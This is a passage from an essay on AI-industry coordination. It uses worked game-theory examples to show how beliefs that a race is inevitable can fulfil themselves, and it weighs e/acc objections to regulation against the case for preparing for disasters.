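Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money. Langdon Winner warned that beliefs about technology can work the same way. For instance, if companies would like to slow down together but not alone, each may keep going because it believes the others will.

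Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two companies, that racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and that slowing down alone is worth 0. If p is the chance that the other company slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average, which is better than racing if p is above one half. So with the same technology and interests, the companies will slow down or race depending on whether they trust each other.

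Confidence that others will cooperate matters more as the group grows. Suppose there are five companies, slowing down works only if all five do it, and each decides independently. A company that thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to join puts the chance of all four joining at 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, so it slows down. If it thinks each is 80 percent likely to join, the chance falls to 41 percent, so it races. If all five race, observers may take this as proof that no agreement was ever possible.

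Drago thinks something like this is already happening. He calls the belief in inevitability a recruiting tactic, and says people won't develop alternatives while they believe none can succeed. This is plausible, but he offers no data on how many engineers or investors the belief has influenced. The belief also can't explain every failure to coordinate, since optimism alone would not have helped the two states that each bought a weapon neither wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for common rules in 2026, which could mean that they wanted to slow down together or that each mainly wanted its rivals to slow down.

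### Too much faith in control

The e/acc notes argue that regulators work with simple models of a chaotic system, that information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt office at the top can ruin the whole scheme. These are serious objections to large plans, including Stewart's planetary organisation. But if the system is too unpredictable to steer, nobody can promise that it will turn out well when left alone. The notes appeal to "faith" here, and competition can correct a mistake only if somebody survives it. Many kinds of steering, such as fuel taxes, also need no model of the whole economy.

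False confidence can leave a country unprepared. In 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build its own bomb, but it took four. He thought so partly because the United States and Britain were buying up the best uranium ore.

A government that hopes to prevent a disaster should usually prepare for it as well. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000, and preparations costing 50 would halve the damage. If a ban has a chance p of working, the preparations save 500(1 − p) on average, which exceeds their cost if p is below 0.9. A government that is 80 percent sure its ban will work should still pay for the preparations.
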